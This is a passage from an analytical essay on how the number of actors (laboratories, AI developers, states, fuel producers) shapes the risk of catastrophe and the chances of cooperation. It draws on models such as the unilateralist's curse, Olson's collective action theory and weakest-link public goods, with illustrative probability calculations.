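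For a worst case, they used the 2.4% annual escape probability in a government assessment of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. This raises the chance of an escape to 91%. They also estimated a 1% to 30% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the high figures gives a 27% chance of a pandemic within ten years, and the low ones give about 0.2%. Both results assume ten laboratories.

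A better count of laboratories would change the estimated risk much less. As of 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026). That figure covers only one kind of virus, so it isn't a full count of groups that have enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, replacing 10 laboratories with 14 raises the ten-year chance of at least one escape from 18% to 24%.

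Experts disagree far more about the probability. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a comparison of two estimates that started from the same infection data. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the ferret experiments, allowed for his laboratory's special precautions and concluded that a pandemic would occur once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

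### Copying, racing and deterrence

Actors that copy one another share mistakes. Suppose 12 AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of deploying a system with a disastrous flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one developer deploys such a system in a given year is 11.4%. If all 12 use the same method and it fails either for everyone or for no one, that chance falls to 1%, but the failure would happen at all 12 developers at once.

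Copying can also raise the risk over time. Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that after one spectacular attack, many more people would think of carrying out another. The independent formula does not account for this because it keeps p the same whatever the other actors have done.

A race can make every participant more dangerous. Bostrom imagines that scientists on the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

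Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lone AI developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that each rival adds 0.1 percentage points to every developer's chance because they all take less care. With 12 developers, each has a 1.2% chance, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 13.5%, compared with 1.2% if racing had no effect. Halving the number of developers would therefore reduce the total risk by much more than half.

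Deterrence can make risk fall as the number of actors grows. The United States used atomic bombs in war when no other country had them, and nobody has used one in war since, although nine states now have them. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could strike back after a surprise attack, which gave each a strong reason not to start a war. But Bostrom notes that some scholars credit luck for much of the Cold War's peaceful outcome, so the record doesn't prove that adding nuclear powers is safe. Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, so it would probably work better on states and companies than on an anonymous person with a virus.

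### Weak actors, strong actors and the number of steps

Most harmful projects require several steps, and an actor that fails at any of them fails altogether. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack this way. It assumes that weak actors are very numerous and strong ones rare, and that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve.

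Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak actors who each pass a step with probability 0.1, and 10 strong actors who each pass with probability 0.9. If everyone tried, the expected number of successes would be:

| Steps | Weak actors | Strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

With six steps, almost all successes would come from strong actors, even though weak actors are a thousand times as numerous. With two steps, more than nine in ten successes would come from weak actors. Similarly, in Sandberg and Nelson's model, any attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but weak actors could quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps fell.

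The number of weak actors therefore matters a lot when a task has few steps and little when it has many. With six steps, doubling the number of weak actors raises their expected successes only from 0.01 to 0.02. Making them more capable has a much larger effect. If AI tripled their chance of passing each step from 0.1 to 0.3, their expected successes would rise to 7.3, more than the strong actors could expect.

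The table also assumes that weak and strong actors are equally willing to try. With four steps, an attack would be more likely to come from a weak actor if each weak actor were more than 6.6 times as likely to try as a strong one.

Righetti's model of lone attackers combines ability and willingness. In a scenario where AI enlarges the group of people who could rebuild a virus elevenfold, he estimates that the yearly chance of one of them causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less than sevenfold, so the average person in the larger group is about 40% less likely to cause an epidemic than the average person in the original group.

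### Montague's disagreement

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, describes Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion differently. By his account, they argued that disgruntled students and amateur biologists each pose little danger but together account for most of the danger from misused biotechnology. He argues against this view.

Their abstract contradicts him, stating that the likely perpetrator would be "highly powered, despite lower-powered actors being far more numerous". Montague may have been thinking of their warning that weak actors could take over if the number of steps fell, but that warning was conditional and was not their main result. The mistake is surprising, since he thanks both of them for criticizing earlier versions of his theory.

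Montague's own conclusion is close to their finding that the hardest step is the main limit on an actor. He argues that one step is vastly harder than the rest, because nobody can calculate from a new organism's design how it will spread in the real world. He argues that only a well-funded group that intended to cause harm could do the testing, which would rule out both lone attackers and accidental inventors. In the example with 10,000 weak actors, if five of the six steps became certain but the sixth still had a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of successes would remain 0.01.

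Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, but he offers no measurements. His argument is also about new organisms, so he doesn't show that Esvelt's 5,000 people lack the skill to copy a known pathogen. He considers known pathogens less dangerous because doctors already understand them.

The historical record supports the view that strong actors have been the main danger so far. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists 11 states that ran offensive biological weapons programs in the 20th century and 18 cases of known or possible use. One Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The paper also cites a review that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of them, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed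 anyone, and five people died. But nearly all of these cases happened before modern biotechnology became cheap, so they are weaker evidence about the future.

### Harms that need one actor and harms that add up

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways people's contributions to a shared benefit can combine. Under summation, the benefit is the sum of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is as large as the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it is as large as the largest.

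Emissions follow the summation rule. Preventing the release of a pandemic virus follows the weakest-link rule, because one release is enough to undo everyone else's precautions. Barrett divides international problems in nearly the same way in *Why cooperate*. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book in *Book Review*, gives the example of polio, which the world can eradicate only if every country takes part. Slowing climate change doesn't require Monaco or Montenegro to take part, because they emit so little.

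The number of actors has very different effects under these two rules. Suppose each actor has a 99.9% chance of keeping a promise. If they are equal-sized emitters who promised to stop, the expected cut in their emissions is 99.9%, whether there are 12 of them or 5,000. If they promised never to release a virus, the chance that all of them keep the promise is 98.8% for 12 actors and 0.7% for 5,000.

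Hirshleifer also argued that people should be less tempted to rely on others' efforts under the weakest-link rule, since their own failure would ruin the result for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong experimental support for this. But the theory assumes that everyone wants the shared benefit, so it is more reassuring about a dozen laboratories that all want to avoid an accident than about thousands of strangers, one of whom may want a pandemic.

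### The unilateralist's curse

A large group can also cause harm even when all its members mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the most optimistic member, whose estimate is likely to be too high.

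They assume that each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each member has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one member does so follows the same formula as before:

| Members who could act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
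|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 12 | 87% |

With 5,000 members, a wrong decision is practically certain. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

For pathogens, the unilateralist's curse affects the number of capable actors as well as what they do. If a dozen scientists knew which virus could cause a pandemic, one of them might publish its sequence, sincerely believing this would help vaccine research. Thousands of people could then assemble the virus. Likewise, any AI developer can release a model's weights, even if all the others think that is too dangerous.

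Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should hold back more than their own judgment suggests, or let the group decide. If five members each have a 16% chance of being wrong and anyone can act alone, the chance of a mistake is 58%, because only one of them has to be wrong. A majority vote reduces it to 3%, because at least three would have to be wrong. A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the safety concerns. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

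Deferring to the group would sometimes suppress useful dissent. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the wishes of most people with access to them. They reply that past dissent may seem more beneficial than it was because people remember the successes, and that a rule can consider the views of everyone affected, not only those able to act. The risk is also lower than calculated when group members share information, because their errors aren't independent.

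### Which pattern AI fits

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of dangerous technology. One kind would let many people cause mass destruction, and a few of them would want to. Another would give a few powerful actors strong reasons to do something destructive. A third would lead many actors to each do slight damage that adds up, as with emissions.

The number of actors matters most when the danger comes from the rare person who would choose to do harm. If only one in a million people who could launch a nuclear strike would choose to, there would be little risk from a handful of people with that ability. But if fear of being attacked first gives ordinary leaders a reason to strike, even two leaders who can do so are dangerous.

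AI currently best fits the pattern of a few powerful actors, at least for dangers that only the most advanced models could pose. Few organizations can train such models, and they are competing. A developer that sees a 1% chance of disaster in its next model may build it anyway if it expects a rival to build one just as dangerous. This reasoning is one answer to Grace's question about what would stop the heads of the leading AI companies from agreeing to pause.

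The main dispute is over how long the dangerous abilities would stay with those companies. In Sandberg and Nelson's terms, releasing a model's weights removes several steps at once for everyone else, which is when weak actors can overtake strong ones. If a downloadable model some months behind the best is good enough to cause a catastrophe, the number of frontier developers shows only how many actors will have the ability first. If the catastrophe requires the best model, or if defenders can use their lead to prepare, the number of developers matters for longer.

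It is also unclear whom to count. Sotos would include AI systems among the actors if they had the means to end civilization. A single developer may run many thousands of copies of one model, but counting them as independent actors in the formula would be a mistake, because they would share the same flaws.

### Olson's case for small groups

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a group will pay for a shared benefit alone if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the cost:

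member's share × total benefit > cost

Suppose something would be worth $100 million to a group and cost $20 million. In a group of four equal members, each would gain $25 million, so any one of them would be willing to pay the whole cost. In a group of ten, each would gain only $10 million, and nobody would pay alone. Members of a small group can also notice more easily who isn't contributing, and they have fewer relationships to manage. The number of pairs is 3 among three companies, 66 among 12, and 528 among 33.

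Olson's argument applies less well to AI companies than their small number suggests. If they held back a dangerous model, they would bear most of the cost, while most of the benefit would go to billions of other people. Each company's share of the benefit could therefore be tiny even if there were only three companies. The exception is a disaster that would also ruin the companies and kill their leaders, but only if those leaders believed it was likely.

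### Rivals who can't agree

Two actors are enough for cooperation to fail. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but if both break it, both end up worse off than if they had kept it. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, explains that states facing this problem only once, with no authority above them, can't sustain the outcome that is best for them together.

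Suppose two AI developers would each get a payoff of 3 if both paused and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 4 and the other would get 0. Racing gives each developer 1 more than pausing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. If they face the same choice repeatedly, and breaking the agreement once would end it for good, pausing is worthwhile as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But if the payoff for racing alone were 10 instead of 4, they would have to value the next round at least 78% as much. A company that expects the winner of the race to dominate the industry permanently may not care much about the next round.

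The Cold War was mainly a contest between two superpowers, about as few actors as a negotiation can have. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb wanted international control of atomic energy, but governments largely ignored them, and the world's nuclear arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

A small group can also fail to agree because each member has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when one member can block something useful. If each of five parties has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. With 12 parties the chance rises to 87%, so five is better, but it is still too many if all of them must consent. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each block a resolution and often have.

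How an agreement treats countries that don't join can matter more than how many do. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, provided for trade sanctions against countries that refused to take part once enough others had joined, and most of the world's states eventually did. According to Anomaly, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change required cuts from only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. It was less successful than the Montreal Protocol, despite requiring action from fewer countries. Anomaly adds that replacing ozone-damaging chemicals was also much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, so the comparison doesn't show that sanctions would have made Kyoto succeed.

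### State-owned fuel producers as a test

Fossil fuels are a test of whether agreement is easier among few actors. Half of emissions come from 33 producers, or about 15 actors if state-owned producers are grouped by government. A government can commit all of its companies at once and doesn't have to persuade private shareholders to accept lower profits.

So far, this hasn't produced an agreement to cut production. Several of the governments that own the largest producers helped block the plan to move away from fossil fuels at the 2025 climate summit. They would have to regulate companies whose profits help fund their budgets. Other countries can't easily force them to do so, and the usual way to make a company comply, a law passed by its government, doesn't help when that government owns the company.

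Several of the same governments have repeatedly agreed through OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, to limit production in order to raise the price of oil. This fits Olson's theory, since the exporters share the extra revenue among themselves, while the benefits of a stable climate go to everyone. His theory also predicts that a few producers with a lot to lose will organize better than billions of people who each have a little to gain. Having few producers can therefore make climate policy easier to block.

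Private companies can also be an obstacle. Anomaly thinks the United States and Australia were reluctant to join the Kyoto Protocol partly because dominant domestic energy companies pressured them. Private AI companies could likewise use their wealth to resist regulation, and a government that considers them vital to its military strength may protect them as if it owned them.

### Whether few actors will stay few

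An agreement among today's leaders loses much of its value if others can soon replace them. The number of states with nuclear weapons rose only from one to nine in more than 70 years, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. The spread was also slow because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

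Advanced chips might similarly limit the number of AI developers, as Belfield hopes, but the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. A pause by the leading developers would also give others time to catch up and a chance to win the leaders' customers. Negotiators would therefore need to include the organizations that could reach the frontier while the agreement was in force, or control the supply of something those organizations need.
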